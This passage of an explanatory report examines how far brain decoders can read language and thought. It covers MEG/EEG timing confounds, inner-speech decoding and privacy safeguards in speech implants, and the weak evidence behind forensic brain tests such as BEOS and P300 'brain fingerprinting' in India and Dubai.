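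To find out how much this helped, Jayalath and Parker Jones used MEG from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. They trained the same kind of network on the real recordings and on an artificial signal unrelated to the brain, both cut at the same moments. The network chose among the 50 most frequent words, so guessing would be right 2% of the time.

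| What the network received | Correct words |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal with no overlap between pieces | 5.8% |

Replacing the brain recordings with an artificial signal barely reduced accuracy. The 9.5% figure better indicates what the network can learn from a single response to a word. The artificial signal also did about as well as real MEG in two other datasets and when the researchers applied the trained networks to 32 other listeners. A further clue from the original study is that decoding whole sentences together improved accuracy in most of its nine datasets, but not in the two that displayed every word for the same length of time.

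Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty might have had the same flaw, since it cuts its recordings at each key press and people type some letter pairs faster than others. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran the same check on it. The model identified 6.8% of characters from an artificial signal, compared with 34.9% from real MEG recordings and about 3.5% by chance. These figures give rare letters the same weight as common ones. Timing therefore explains very little of version 1's performance, and version 2 doesn't receive the key timings.

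The length of a recording can help a decoder just as much. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced MEG with random noise of the same duration in a system that decoded sentences of varying length. The system still chose the next piece of text correctly 66.3% of the time. They then used a stricter task in which every piece of recording lasted three seconds, no test material appeared in training, and the decoder had to find the matching audio clip in a fixed list. With noise, the decoder now scored close to chance. With real MEG, it found the right clip among 1,464 in 44% of cases, and among 825 in 22% of cases in a second dataset. With EEG, in a third dataset, it scored near chance.

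These are the firmest results in the dispute, because the MEG signal remains after the controls remove the known shortcuts. But the decoder would be of limited use to an eavesdropper, because it matched brain activity to sounds the researchers already had. Such a system might help establish which of several recordings a person was listening to, but it cannot transcribe speech that nobody recorded.

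### Will more data close the gap?

Researchers who are optimistic about non-invasive decoding answer that accuracy keeps rising with data. The broadest evidence comes from the single-word study, in which 723 people read or heard five million words in three languages. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the training data doubled, with no clear sign of levelling off. Hours of recording per person seemed to matter more than total hours. Averaging the decoder's predictions over repeated occurrences of a word doubled accuracy in most datasets. In the best dataset, averaging over eight occurrences put the right word among the top ten predictions nearly 80% of the time.

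The timing problem weakens this evidence, because more data and more repetition also give a network a better estimate of how long each word usually lasts. Jayalath and Parker Jones support the optimists with cleaner evidence. They decoded each word separately and then used a language model to choose among the likely sentences. On a set of short requests such as a patient might make, the word error rate was 65.6% with one brain response per word and 36.6% with five. Each part did worse alone, with an error rate of 74.3% for the brain data without the language model and 73.8% for the language model without the brain data. When the combined system was given random noise, the rate rose to 97.1%, so this decoder passes the test that the EEG models failed.

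The test conditions made decoding easier. The researchers gave the decoder the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence, and it chose from a vocabulary of 92 words. They had assembled the sentences from separate recordings of a person listening to single words in other contexts. They also instructed the language model that the sentence would be a patient's request to hospital staff, and the error rate rose to 55.2% with a more general instruction. Someone trying to read an unsuspecting person's mind would not have the word list, word timings or repeats.

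The optimists' second argument is that Brain2Qwerty improves with more training data. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of data to roughly 25% with 90 hours, and had not levelled off. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if each 4.5-fold increase in data removed another 25 points, the error rate would reach zero at about 400 hours, which is hardly credible for a noisy signal recorded outside the skull. It is not known where the error rate will level off, and 25% is still far above the implant's 1.6%.

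Better use of existing recordings may reduce how much data each new person has to contribute. *MEG-XL* presents a model that first learns general patterns from many people's MEG, and then matches earlier word decoders using less data from each person, for example one hour instead of 50. For surveillance, this matters more than a few points of accuracy, because one hour is far easier to obtain than 50. The finding needs some caution, because *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), which builds on this model, corrects defects in the released training and evaluation code. It also reports that after retraining, some words never reached the model's top ten out of 50 candidates, even though their scores contained useful information. Both systems were given the start time of each word.

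### Portable recording and covert use

The MEG machines in these studies cannot be used secretly. TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen* explains that the scanner needs a shielded room to keep out the Earth's magnetic field, and that a slight tilt of the head spoils the signal. Lévy and colleagues hope that optically pumped magnetometers, newer sensors that work at room temperature, could make MEG wearable. The Decoder reports that version 2 loses little accuracy with half its sensors, which suggests that a lighter device could be enough.

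Wearable sensors would solve the problem of the machine's size and perhaps that of head movement. The wearer would still need a shielded room or some other way to cancel the Earth's magnetic field, and would notice the helmet. More hospitals and laboratories could realistically afford MEG, and in time perhaps a police force or security service could too. That would make open or coerced recording easier, but it would do little to help secret recording.

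Consumers can already buy EEG equipment, unlike MEG equipment, and the obstacle is the quality of the signal. Meta's 67% error rate came from a laboratory cap with 61 scalp electrodes, worn by people who sat still and typed sentences they had just read. Each person provided less than an hour of data, and Meta did not include EEG in the ten-hour study, so nobody knows how much the error rate would have fallen with more data. A better EEG decoder would be a more serious privacy problem than a better MEG decoder, because it could also be used on recordings that people have already handed over.

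Brain2Qwerty also shows how someone could collect training data unnoticed. The model is trained on brain recordings paired with typed text. An employer who issued both an EEG headset and a laptop would accumulate such pairs during ordinary work, without a training session that the employee could refuse. At present, the resulting decoder would be much less accurate than the keystroke log the employer already had. It would threaten privacy only if it also worked on sentences the employee considered but did not type.

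## Inner speech decoded from brain implants

Speech implants avoid the weak or delayed signals that limit scanners and headsets, because their electrodes sit on or among the brain cells that control speech. Some paralysed people already use them for everyday conversation. Designers intend the implants to decode attempted speech, and most earlier research suggested that they would pick up little else, but Kunz and colleagues found in 2025 that silent words also show up in the signal.

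### How a speech implant works

A surgeon places small grids of electrodes in the strip of motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) describes a system with four grids of 64 electrodes each. As the user tries to speak, a neural network uses the activity of nearby neurons to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English. Language models then assemble the sounds into the most likely sentence, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.

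The user, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) whom the researchers call T15, ran the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. His own conversation was harder to decode, and he rated only 53% of sentences as fully correct straight away.

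Over time T15 stopped using his voice and only mouthed his words, which took less effort. Card and colleagues call this "silent speech", but he was still moving his face, so it is a form of attempted speech rather than inner speech.

### Silent words in the motor cortex

Kunz and colleagues studied T15 and three other people who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Of those three, two had ALS and one had had a stroke. In the first experiment, the participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words, and a simple program had to identify each word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For T12, a woman with ALS, the program identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying.

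Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity whether people tried to say it or imagined saying it, but the pattern was weaker when they imagined it. Hearing a word or reading it silently also produced a related pattern. For T16, the woman who had had a stroke, the program identified words she heard more accurately (92.1%) than words she tried to say (80.0%). Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* that an implant might mistake speech the user hears for speech the user intends.

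Three of the participants then read whole sentences from a screen and said them inwardly at their own pace while the decoder worked in real time. The training data combined up to an hour of inner speech with older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Participants T15 and T16 also used the 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54% in tests of 15 to 29 sentences.

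The participants cooperated fully. Each chose the kind of inner speech they could sustain most consistently, and T15 imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out. They had reason to want the system to work, because inner speech is less tiring than attempted speech.

A smaller experiment matters more for surveillance. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders only on attempted speech, then applied them to inner speech. The decoders performed better than chance for all three participants. Better than chance meant only that the output matched the right sentence better than it matched other sentences, so most of the words could still be wrong. But the result shows that someone who trains an implant for ordinary conversation also supplies data that could help decode their inner speech.

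### Tests of uninstructed thought

The researchers had supplied the words in all these experiments. To get closer to private thought, they set tasks in which people tend to talk to themselves, without telling participants to do so.

T12 saw a row of three arrows, such as up, right, up. She held them in memory, then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, a program could identify, with better-than-chance accuracy, which of two sequences she was remembering. The two sequences differed in one arrow, and the program succeeded whether that arrow was first, second or third.

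Two control tasks suggest that the program was not picking up her plans to move her hand. When she had to remember only one arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing, the program could not identify its direction. It also failed when she memorised a three-line drawing, which she could keep in mind as a picture. When the researchers later told her to memorise arrows either in words or as an image, the signal was stronger with words. T16 showed a weaker effect, and only after the cue to start moving.

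In the second task, T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted those of one shape and colour, of which there were 10 to 20. Kunz and colleagues used a decoder trained on inner speech and let it output only number words. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. With the ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16. An eavesdropper might have guessed from this output that they were counting, but would have learned little about the total.

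The third task came closest to free thought. Participants were asked, for example, to think of a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when they were thinking of something verbal than when they were trying to clear their minds. This difference shows that something like speech was occurring, but not its content. The output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what anyone had thought.

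Attempts to decode free thought produced nothing intelligible, for several reasons. Even with prepared sentences and willing participants, the large-vocabulary decoder got roughly a quarter to a half of the words wrong, and passing thoughts probably produce fainter and less regular signals. Nobody has a transcript of such thoughts to train a decoder on. Kunz and colleagues add that a private monologue may never form definite words, which would leave no sentence in the motor cortex to decode. They expect decoding to be most feasible for thoughts that are already verbal, such as counting, memorising a list or recalling song lyrics.

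The risk may also differ between people. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* reports that speech motor areas are more active when inner speech seems louder to the person, so inner speech may be easier to decode in people who experience it as loud.

Experiments with implants have shown that inner speech can be decoded when a person silently says words on request. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats these experiments as having settled whether inner speech can be decoded at all, without limiting the claim to requested words. Kunz and colleagues write that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences during free thought, though better recording technology may change that.

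### Two safeguards against accidental output

A patient would not want an implant to announce a private remark about a visitor. Kunz and colleagues therefore looked for a difference between attempted and inner speech that a decoder could use. They mixed the two at random within the same session and found that activity shifted in a consistent direction when people meant to speak. If *a* is the average pattern of activity for attempted speech and *b* the average for inner speech, this direction is

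*v* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|

The researchers call this the motor-intent dimension. It was present even in the fourth participant, T17, who could move only his eyes, so it does not depend on moving the mouth.

The first safeguard is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. The researchers labelled attempted sentences in the training data with their sounds and inner sentences as silence. On recorded data, this largely stopped the decoder from producing output during inner speech, without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. The researchers have not yet tested this safeguard in live use.

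The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech and so cannot use a decoder that ignores it. The system prints nothing until the user silently says an unlocking phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which rarely comes up by accident. T12 tried this in real time with 40 sentences, each once with the phrase and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of 80 cases (98.75%).

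This is a good result, but it is consistent with a wide range of leak rates. If the one error was an unwanted unlocking, the rate was 1 in 40, and a person who silently said 1,000 sentences in a day would see about 25 of them on the screen. If the error was a missed phrase, there were no unwanted unlockings, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. T12 was also told to say the test sentences inwardly, and stray thoughts might trigger the system less often because they are fainter.

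Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues use the term "executory control" for control over whether to say anything and what to say. They point out that start signals of this kind may slow and interrupt conversation. Users may therefore want to leave the system unlocked for long periods, which would remove the protection.

The first safeguard may also conflict with the direction of the field. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes a move towards systems that work reliably for both attempted and imagined speech, which a decoder cannot do if it treats imagined speech as silence.

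### Protection from whoever controls the software

Both safeguards work only if the people running the software want to keep the user's thoughts private, so neither would stop a manufacturer, researcher or intruder who wanted to read them.

Training a decoder to ignore inner speech changes the decoder but leaves the recording as it was. Anyone who holds the recording can run a different decoder on it. Kunz and colleagues showed how little the motor-intent signal hides when they removed it from the data mathematically. For a recorded pattern *x*, they calculated

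*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

which takes out the part of the pattern that lies along the motor-intent direction. The program then confused attempted words with inner ones more often, but it identified the words themselves about as well as before. The signal is useful for judging whether a person meant to speak, and it does nothing to encrypt what they said.

The unlocking phrase offers even less protection against an insider. To detect the phrase, the system has to decode the user's inner speech even while it is locked, so locking only withholds the decoded text. An operator who saved the text before that step would have all of it, while the user would see a blank screen.

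T15's home system has a stronger protection, a "privacy mode" that stops the recording of data, so researchers cannot analyse those periods later. But T15 has to switch it on. Card and colleagues saved the data from all his other sessions and used them to train new decoders. His speech decoder runs continuously in the background for up to 19 hours at a stretch, so the saved recordings may contain traces of inner speech that a later decoder could read, even if today's software cannot.

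Keeping recordings benefits him because constant retraining helps make the decoder so accurate. Deleting the raw signals once the system has learned from them would reduce the risk, but researchers could no longer test better decoders on old data. Protection against the operator has to come from limits on what the system records, how long anyone keeps the data and who can access it.

### Movement commands and meaning

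Speech-implant researchers have often answered privacy worries by pointing to where in the brain they record. One researcher, quoted in Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again*, says that decoding comes "after a thought has happened", once the person has chosen the words and how to move the vocal tract.

Sankaran and Chiong use the same idea to contrast motor decoders, which read movement commands, with decoders of meaning. The motor cortex is the last cortical stage before speech, and some of its cells are only two connections away from the vocal tract. Strong activity there usually indicates that the person wants to say something to someone, which Sankaran and Chiong call communicative intent. Activity in the meaning network does not indicate this intent, so they consider motor decoders less suited to surveillance.

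The arrow experiment partly supports them, because activity in T12's motor cortex revealed nothing about a drawing when she remembered it as a picture. The Texas decoder and Horikawa's captioning system, by contrast, could describe silent films because they read activity related to meaning or visual content. Motor decoding appears to detect only thoughts in the form of words. The motor-intent signal also fits their argument, since it is a measurable sign that a person is trying to speak.

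Sankaran and Chiong accept that other results count against relying on location alone. Inner speech, silent reading and listening all produced signals in the motor cortex, though none of these is an attempt to communicate. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* also cites an implant that decoded inner speech in real time from the supramarginal gyrus, a language area outside the motor cortex. Words that people read, heard and said aloud produced similar activity there. This region lies somewhere between the two extremes in Sankaran and Chiong's account, and they say it is unclear whether signals from such intermediate stages reveal an intention to speak.

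The comparison also depends on what an eavesdropper wants. A decoder of meaning can reach more kinds of thought than a motor decoder, but it returns only a paraphrase. A motor decoder works from the sounds of the words, so it could recover exact wording. If both improved, the motor decoder would produce the more damaging transcript of anything the person had rehearsed in words, such as a password or a planned answer to a question.

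Some patients need implants that decode meaning, because a stroke or ALS can destroy the motor cells that an ordinary speech implant relies on. Sankaran and Chiong therefore do not propose banning such decoding, but would have researchers test whether a decoder trained on deliberate communication also works on signals the person did not mean to communicate. Kunz and colleagues had already run a version of that test on motor decoders in 2025 and found that the decoders did work on such signals, with qualifications.

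### Who could be exposed

Very few people have speech implants so far. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, began a speech trial called VOICE in October 2025, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives its completion date as October 2028. The trial is due to enrol about six people, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a 125,000-word vocabulary.

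News coverage has presented Neuralink's trial as turning thought into speech. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes the trial's third participant as communicating by thinking words, and *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) uses similar terms. IT之家 notes that Neuralink has not said what kind of task produced its figures. They may come from attempted speech, so they do not show that Neuralink has improved on Kunz and colleagues' results for inner speech.

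A competitor, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. This is a harder test than copying sentences because she chose her own words, but it still involved only words she meant to say.

More people have implants for controlling a computer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that over 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies, and that in November 2026 the company said US regulators had approved a pivotal trial, a later-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. Whether such implants could reveal inner speech depends on where the electrodes are. Kunz and colleagues excluded an array in the hand area of T16's motor cortex from their analysis because it did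 not reliably pick up speech signals. But T15 moves his computer's cursor with electrodes in his speech area, so a device that someone uses only as a mouse could also record signals related to speech.

Because the technology requires brain surgery, a police force or employer cannot use it on a person who has no implant. The people exposed are severely disabled patients. Those best placed to read their data are the researchers and companies that run the devices, anyone who breaks into the systems, and possibly police with a legal order. These patients have a harder time refusing to be recorded than a volunteer in a scanner does, because the same device may be their best means of speaking. T15's device can be unplugged from a socket on his skull, but a fully implanted device has no cable, so its user has to trust the software when it shows that recording has stopped.

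For now, implant users' deliberate speech is probably at greater risk than their thoughts. T15 has used his implant to produce nearly two million words in conversations with family, friends, colleagues and doctors. A log of those words would be far more accurate than anything Kunz and colleagues recovered from uninstructed thought, and reading it would require no scientific advances.

The group could grow if companies begin to sell implants to healthy people. Sankaran and Chiong suggest that there may be too few patients with severe speech disorders to repay the investment in speech implants, and that this feeds suspicion that the companies have other motives. Neuralink has at times spoken of merging human intelligence with AI, and Paradromics says its platform is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities".

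## Brain tests on suspects in India and Dubai

Some police forces run brain tests on suspects, using EEG headsets instead of the scanners and implants used by the best decoders. Indian investigators have done so for about two decades, and Dubai Police more recently adopted a similar method. The examiner chooses all the words or pictures in advance, and the software analyzes only how the suspect's brain responds to each one, so the tests do not produce text from thought.

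### P300 testing, or "brain fingerprinting"

The older kind of test looks for the P300, a change in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a person meets something unexpected or meaningful, such as a "boop" after a string of "beeps". The American neuroscientist Lawrence Farwell began turning this response into a forensic test in the mid-1980s and called it brain fingerprinting. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, note that brain activity differs when people meet something they recognise, which could in theory show whether a suspect remembers it. The P300 effect is real, but researchers disagree about how well such tests work outside the laboratory.

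Palmer, in *Time to Take Brain-Fingerprinting Seriously?*, explains the procedure with a staged theft. One member of an audience of 50 takes a phone from a closed drawer in a lecture hall. The examiner then prepares three sets of words and pictures:

- Probes show what only the thief has seen, such as the drawer's green velvet lining and the calculator inside it.
- Targets show what everyone in the room knows, such as the mural on the wall.
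- Irrelevants have nothing to do with the room or the theft.

Each suspect watches 30 to 50 of these items appear in random order. The examiner repeats the sequence many times, for up to three hours, and averages the responses to reduce noise. Everyone should respond strongly to the targets and weakly to the irrelevants. The result is "information present" if the response to the probes looks like the response to the targets, and "information absent" if it looks like the response to the irrelevants.

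Farwell's software gives each result a statistical confidence, often 99.9%. It resamples the recorded responses many times and counts how often the probe curve resembles one of the two comparison curves more than the other. The percentage therefore measures how clearly the curves match, not the probability that the suspect took part in the crime or learned its details by committing it.

Palmer stresses that the test detects knowledge, not lies. A person who opened the drawer to look for a pen would get the same result as the thief. In a real case, the examiner also has to find details that no innocent suspect has picked up from the police, the press or gossip. Two FBI agents who had worked with Farwell and thought the method useful said investigators would need intensive training to collect such details at crime scenes.

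Farwell reports that he has never had a false result. Peter Rosenfeld, a psychologist at Northwestern University, tried to replicate the work and got accuracy as low as 54% in some studies. Farwell replied that Rosenfeld had not followed his protocol. In 2013 four researchers, including Farwell's original co-author Emanuel Donchin, objected that any unexpected event can produce a P300. Rosenfeld had published his own version of the test in 2008, which identified probes with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Another group largely reproduced that result in 2016.

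### How BEOS works

The Indian clinical psychologist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature test (BEOS). It is supposed to detect "experiential knowledge", the memory of having lived through an event, and ignore knowledge gained from reading or hearing about it. If it worked, an innocent suspect who had learned the details of a crime from the police would still pass, which would remove the main weakness of P300 tests such as Farwell's.

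Mukundan's company, Axxonet, built a prototype around 2005. Jonathan Moens investigated its use for the journal *Science*, in an article reprinted as ThePrint's *Police used brain forensics in 700 cases*. He found at least 700 police investigations in which suspects had taken the test, many of them for murder, rape or terrorism. The procedure has five steps:

1. A forensic scientist interviews the police and the suspect to get both versions of events.
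2. The scientist breaks each version into short first-person phrases, such as "I took a knife".
3. The suspect sits quietly in an EEG headset and listens to the phrases. The list also includes neutral sentences, to provide a baseline, and established facts about the suspect.
4. Software analyses the signals from 30 points on the scalp and flags the phrases that seem to have triggered experiential knowledge.
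5. The scientist looks for a run of flagged phrases that describe key parts of the crime.

The last step leaves room for judgement. Deepti Puranik, who says she has run 200 to 300 of these tests, told Moens that a response to "I took a knife" proves nothing by itself, but that a further response to "I held it to his neck" would make it more likely that the person took part.

Axxonet theorizes that an experience leaves traces of its emotions and bodily sensations in the brain, and that remembering the event reactivates them. Anthony Wagner, who directs the Stanford Memory Lab, objects that real memories are hard to tell apart from false ones and from imagination. He also suggests that the software may be detecting a memory formed when the suspect was interviewed. This is likely because the procedure begins with an interview about the crime.

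Even a test that perfectly detected whether someone had experienced a crime would not detect guilt, because a witness has experienced it too. Yadav, Dahiya and Mukundan (2013), in *Differentiating Perpetrator from Witness Using BEOS Profiling*, offered BEOS as a way to tell perpetrators from witnesses as well. That claim is more ambitious than detecting experience and needs its own evidence.

### The evidence for BEOS

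Axxonet most often cites a study that the Directorate of Forensic Science in Gandhinagar, a state laboratory, ran between 2006 and 2008. The researchers had about half of the 110 participants break into a room and steal from a piggy bank. The others learned the facts of the theft but did not take part. BEOS identified about 90% of the thieves and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

Telling the innocent group about the theft was a good choice because it tested the claim that sets BEOS apart from P300 testing. But the laboratory had helped develop the test, and it never published the study in a peer-reviewed journal. The participants also had far less at stake than a murder suspect, and nobody had spent days accusing the innocent ones. Police had already used BEOS in hundreds of cases before the study took place.

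In 2008 a committee of leading neuroscientists appointed by the Indian government reviewed the research and visited forensic laboratories. It found no peer-reviewed support for the idea of experiential knowledge, and found that irrelevant phrases were just as likely as relevant ones to trigger the signal. The second finding was more damaging because the test depends on the difference between them. The committee called the scientific basis "suboptimal" and advised against using BEOS as evidence in court. The Directorate disbanded the committee four months after it finished, on the grounds that not all its members had visited the laboratories.

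Chetan Mukundan, the inventor's son and a director of Axxonet, says that experts who need to know the system's internals have validated it. He also says a foreign law enforcement agency ran a field trial with excellent results, but that the report is confidential. Researchers at India's National Forensic Sciences University, which teaches the method, blame errors on badly trained examiners. This defence makes the test almost impossible to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on the examiner. A wrong result can also harm a suspect whether the test or the examiner caused it.

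Outside scientists cannot settle the matter because Axxonet keeps its algorithm secret. Emily Murphy, a law professor who met the elder Mukundan in 2009, says he would not reveal it to her. Meghana Srivatsav, a psychologist who spent a year at Axxonet, says the company constantly adjusted the system while police were using it in real cases. An accuracy figure from 2008 may therefore describe different software from the version used on suspects today. Palmer concludes that neither BEOS nor the two P300 methods have reached even "foundational validity", which requires independent groups to have repeatedly shown that a method is accurate in the laboratory.

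### What a positive result would mean

Suppose, generously, that BEOS performs as well on real suspects as it did in the piggy-bank study. A 5% rate of false alarms does not mean that a flagged suspect is 95% likely to be guilty. That probability also depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. If this share is *g*, then

probability of guilt after a positive result = 0.90*g* / (0.90*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*))

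The table applies this formula to 2,000 tested suspects.

| Share of tested people who are guilty | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Probability that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 900 | 50 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 180 | 90 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 90 | 95 | 48.6% |

When half the suspects are guilty, the police already have good evidence and the test adds to it. But if they test widely because they have little other evidence, about half of the people they flag are innocent. In Palmer's lecture hall, with one thief among 50 people, a test with these error rates would probably flag the thief and two or three innocent people.

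The 5% figure is uncertain because it rests on roughly three false alarms among about 55 innocent people. A true rate of 10% could easily have produced the same result. If the rate were 10% and 1 in 10 suspects were guilty, a flagged person would be only 50% likely to be guilty. If guilty and innocent people were equally likely to fail, as the committee's finding about irrelevant phrases might suggest, a positive result would not make a suspect any more likely to be guilty.

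Negative results matter too, because some suspects take the test to clear their names. If 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent people took the test, 100 of the guilty and 950 of the innocent would pass, so about one in ten of the people cleared would be guilty.

### From the Sharma conviction to the Selvi ruling

BEOS became known abroad through the case of Aditi Sharma. In 2008 an Indian court sentenced Sharma and her lover to life imprisonment for killing her former fiancé with a sweet containing arsenic. Sharma had agreed to a BEOS test. According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, the test mixed statements about the murder with sentences such as "the sky is blue". The test's developers said the results proved that she had experienced the crime. The legal scholar Henry Greely told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that the judge discussed this evidence at some length, but Greely could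 find nothing on the method except a pamphlet by its creator. Sharma and her lover got bail months later because there was little direct evidence against them.

Two years later, in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India limited such tests. Lower courts had held that a brain test does not force suspects to testify against themselves, because they give no verbal answers. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that giving people narcoanalysis (questioning under a sedative "truth serum"), a polygraph or a brain test (which it called the Brain Electrical Activation Profile) against their will violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty.

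The ruling still allows a test if the suspect agrees to it, has access to a lawyer and records their consent before a magistrate. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2010), the upper house of parliament, that the Court had ordered strict adherence to consent guidelines written for polygraphs. Prosecutors may not use even a voluntary result as evidence, but they may use anything the police find with its help, such as a buried knife.

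Lokaneeta (2023), in *Police investigation and unethical “scientific interrogation”*, argues that the judges should have paid more attention to whether the tests work. The judges noted the doubts about reliability but made consent the main condition. Consent does not make a test more accurate, and consent given in custody is doubtful. The Carnegie Council suggests that some suspects may agree to brain scans to avoid a harsh interrogation.

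Courts have reversed some earlier decisions where police had not obtained proper consent. But Moens found that BEOS still influences bail, where judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly:

- In 2018 a judge granted bail to a headmaster accused of raping a seven-year-old pupil. He wrote that he could reach a conclusion "only with the aid of the results of the three scientific tests", one of which was BEOS. The Supreme Court later overturned the decision because of procedural violations.
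- A man accused of raping a schoolgirl in 2021 asked for the same three tests, passed them, and got bail largely because of the results.
- Also in 2021, a court refused bail to a man accused of rape and murder after BEOS pointed to his guilt. He had taken the test seven years after the crime. Wagner thinks there is very likely no evidence that BEOS can detect memories after such a delay.

The Supreme Court itself gave weight to the tests in 2023, when it sent a murder case to trial. It said an earlier order discharging the suspects had "failed to consider" test results that pointed to their guilt.

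Suspects as well as police ask for these tests. In August 2026, three men accused in the leak of a medical entrance exam asked a Delhi court to let them take a polygraph and a brain test "voluntarily, without any coercion", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test* (2026). An innocent person may have good reason to ask, but once such requests become common, police and judges may start to wonder why other suspects do not make them.

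### Does testing replace torture?

Supporters' main ethical argument is that Indian police have often beaten suspects, and that listening to sentences in a headset is better than a beating. Asha Srivastava, a dean at the National Forensic Sciences University, says she has tested thousands of suspects and describes the aim as making the police "friendly". The Supreme Court of India records in Selvi that lawyers defending compulsory tests similarly called the techniques a softer alternative to what Indians call "third degree" methods.

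Evidence from the 2006 Mumbai train bombings case suggests that police can use BEOS alongside beatings, though it might reduce suffering, even with a high error rate, if it really did replace them. Abdul Wahid Shaikh, whom a court acquitted after nine years, told Moens that officers sometimes took him into custody and forced him to take narcoanalysis, polygraph and BEOS tests. Lokaneeta quotes another defendant, who testified that the woman questioning him during narcoanalysis slapped him and gripped his ear with pliers until he gave the answers she wanted. Some suspects may also consent only because they fear violence, in which case the test depends on the abuse it is meant to replace. A false positive could then make matters worse by convincing officers that an innocent person is hiding something.

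The test has spread nonetheless. Police in the state of Karnataka acquired a system and told all investigating officers to use it, according to South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022). In 2024, a laboratory in Raipur paid the equivalent of about $118,000 for one.

Axxonet says it does not actively pursue sales, but researchers from the National Forensic Sciences University have presented BEOS to officials from Rwanda, Tanzania and Guyana. One of them says Guyana is buying it. Trade data show that a private security company in Singapore bought related equipment in 2018. The Selvi ruling does not bind foreign buyers, so India's consent rules for the test do not apply to them.

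### The Dubai cases

Dubai Police use a P300 test that they have called "Memory Print". Al Amir reports in *Dubai Police use 'brain fingerprint' technology to help snare criminals* that they tested it for a year before using it in a murder investigation. In a later article, *Brain fingerprinting*, Al Amir reports that the trials covered nearly 40 mock crimes and that police had used the test in two real murder cases. In both cases, the test indicated that the suspects knew details of the crime.

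The suspect wears a cap of electrodes and watches pictures that each flash for a fraction of a second. Some show the crime scene, the weapon or the victim's clothes. Both the suspect and the prosecution must first agree to the test. Captain Rashid Al Mansoori, who heads the section responsible, says that a positive result does not establish guilt, because the person might be a witness. He also says that the test proves "without doubt" that a memory of the crime is present, a claim that goes well beyond what P300 research supports.

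Al Amir writes that the device comes from the United States and that several federal agencies found it more than 99% accurate, but does not name the maker. The figure resembles Farwell's claims for his own system. Farwell carried out studies with the FBI, the CIA and the US Navy, but they are not independent because he was an author of all of them. It is unclear whether any of these studies tested the device that Dubai bought. In 2001 the investigative arm of the US Congress reported that federal agencies did not expect to use Farwell's technique.

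The mock-crime tests in Dubai do not provide independent evidence, because the police who wanted to use the device ran them and shared the results with the manufacturer. A further study with the Dubai Police Academy was under way when Al Amir wrote the later article. Al Amir also mentions a project at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand that tested 30 students and 15 prisoners. Palmer, who helped lead it, describes it as a pilot to decide whether Farwell's system deserved fuller trials. Even a good result there would support the general method more than the device tested in Dubai.

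Two solved murders are weak evidence as well. If detectives already strongly suspected the two people tested, a device that always reported "information present" would have the same record. A better study would include innocent people who had heard about the crime, and use examiners who did not know whom the detectives suspected most.

### Could police use a language decoder?

A decoder might seem the natural next step because it would not need a prepared list of phrases. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, told Moens that he expects advances in AI and neurotechnology to lead eventually to "an unbeatable lie detector test". UN Secretary-General António Guterres has already recommended that states ban the coercive use of decoders in justice systems, according to Inside BCI (2026).

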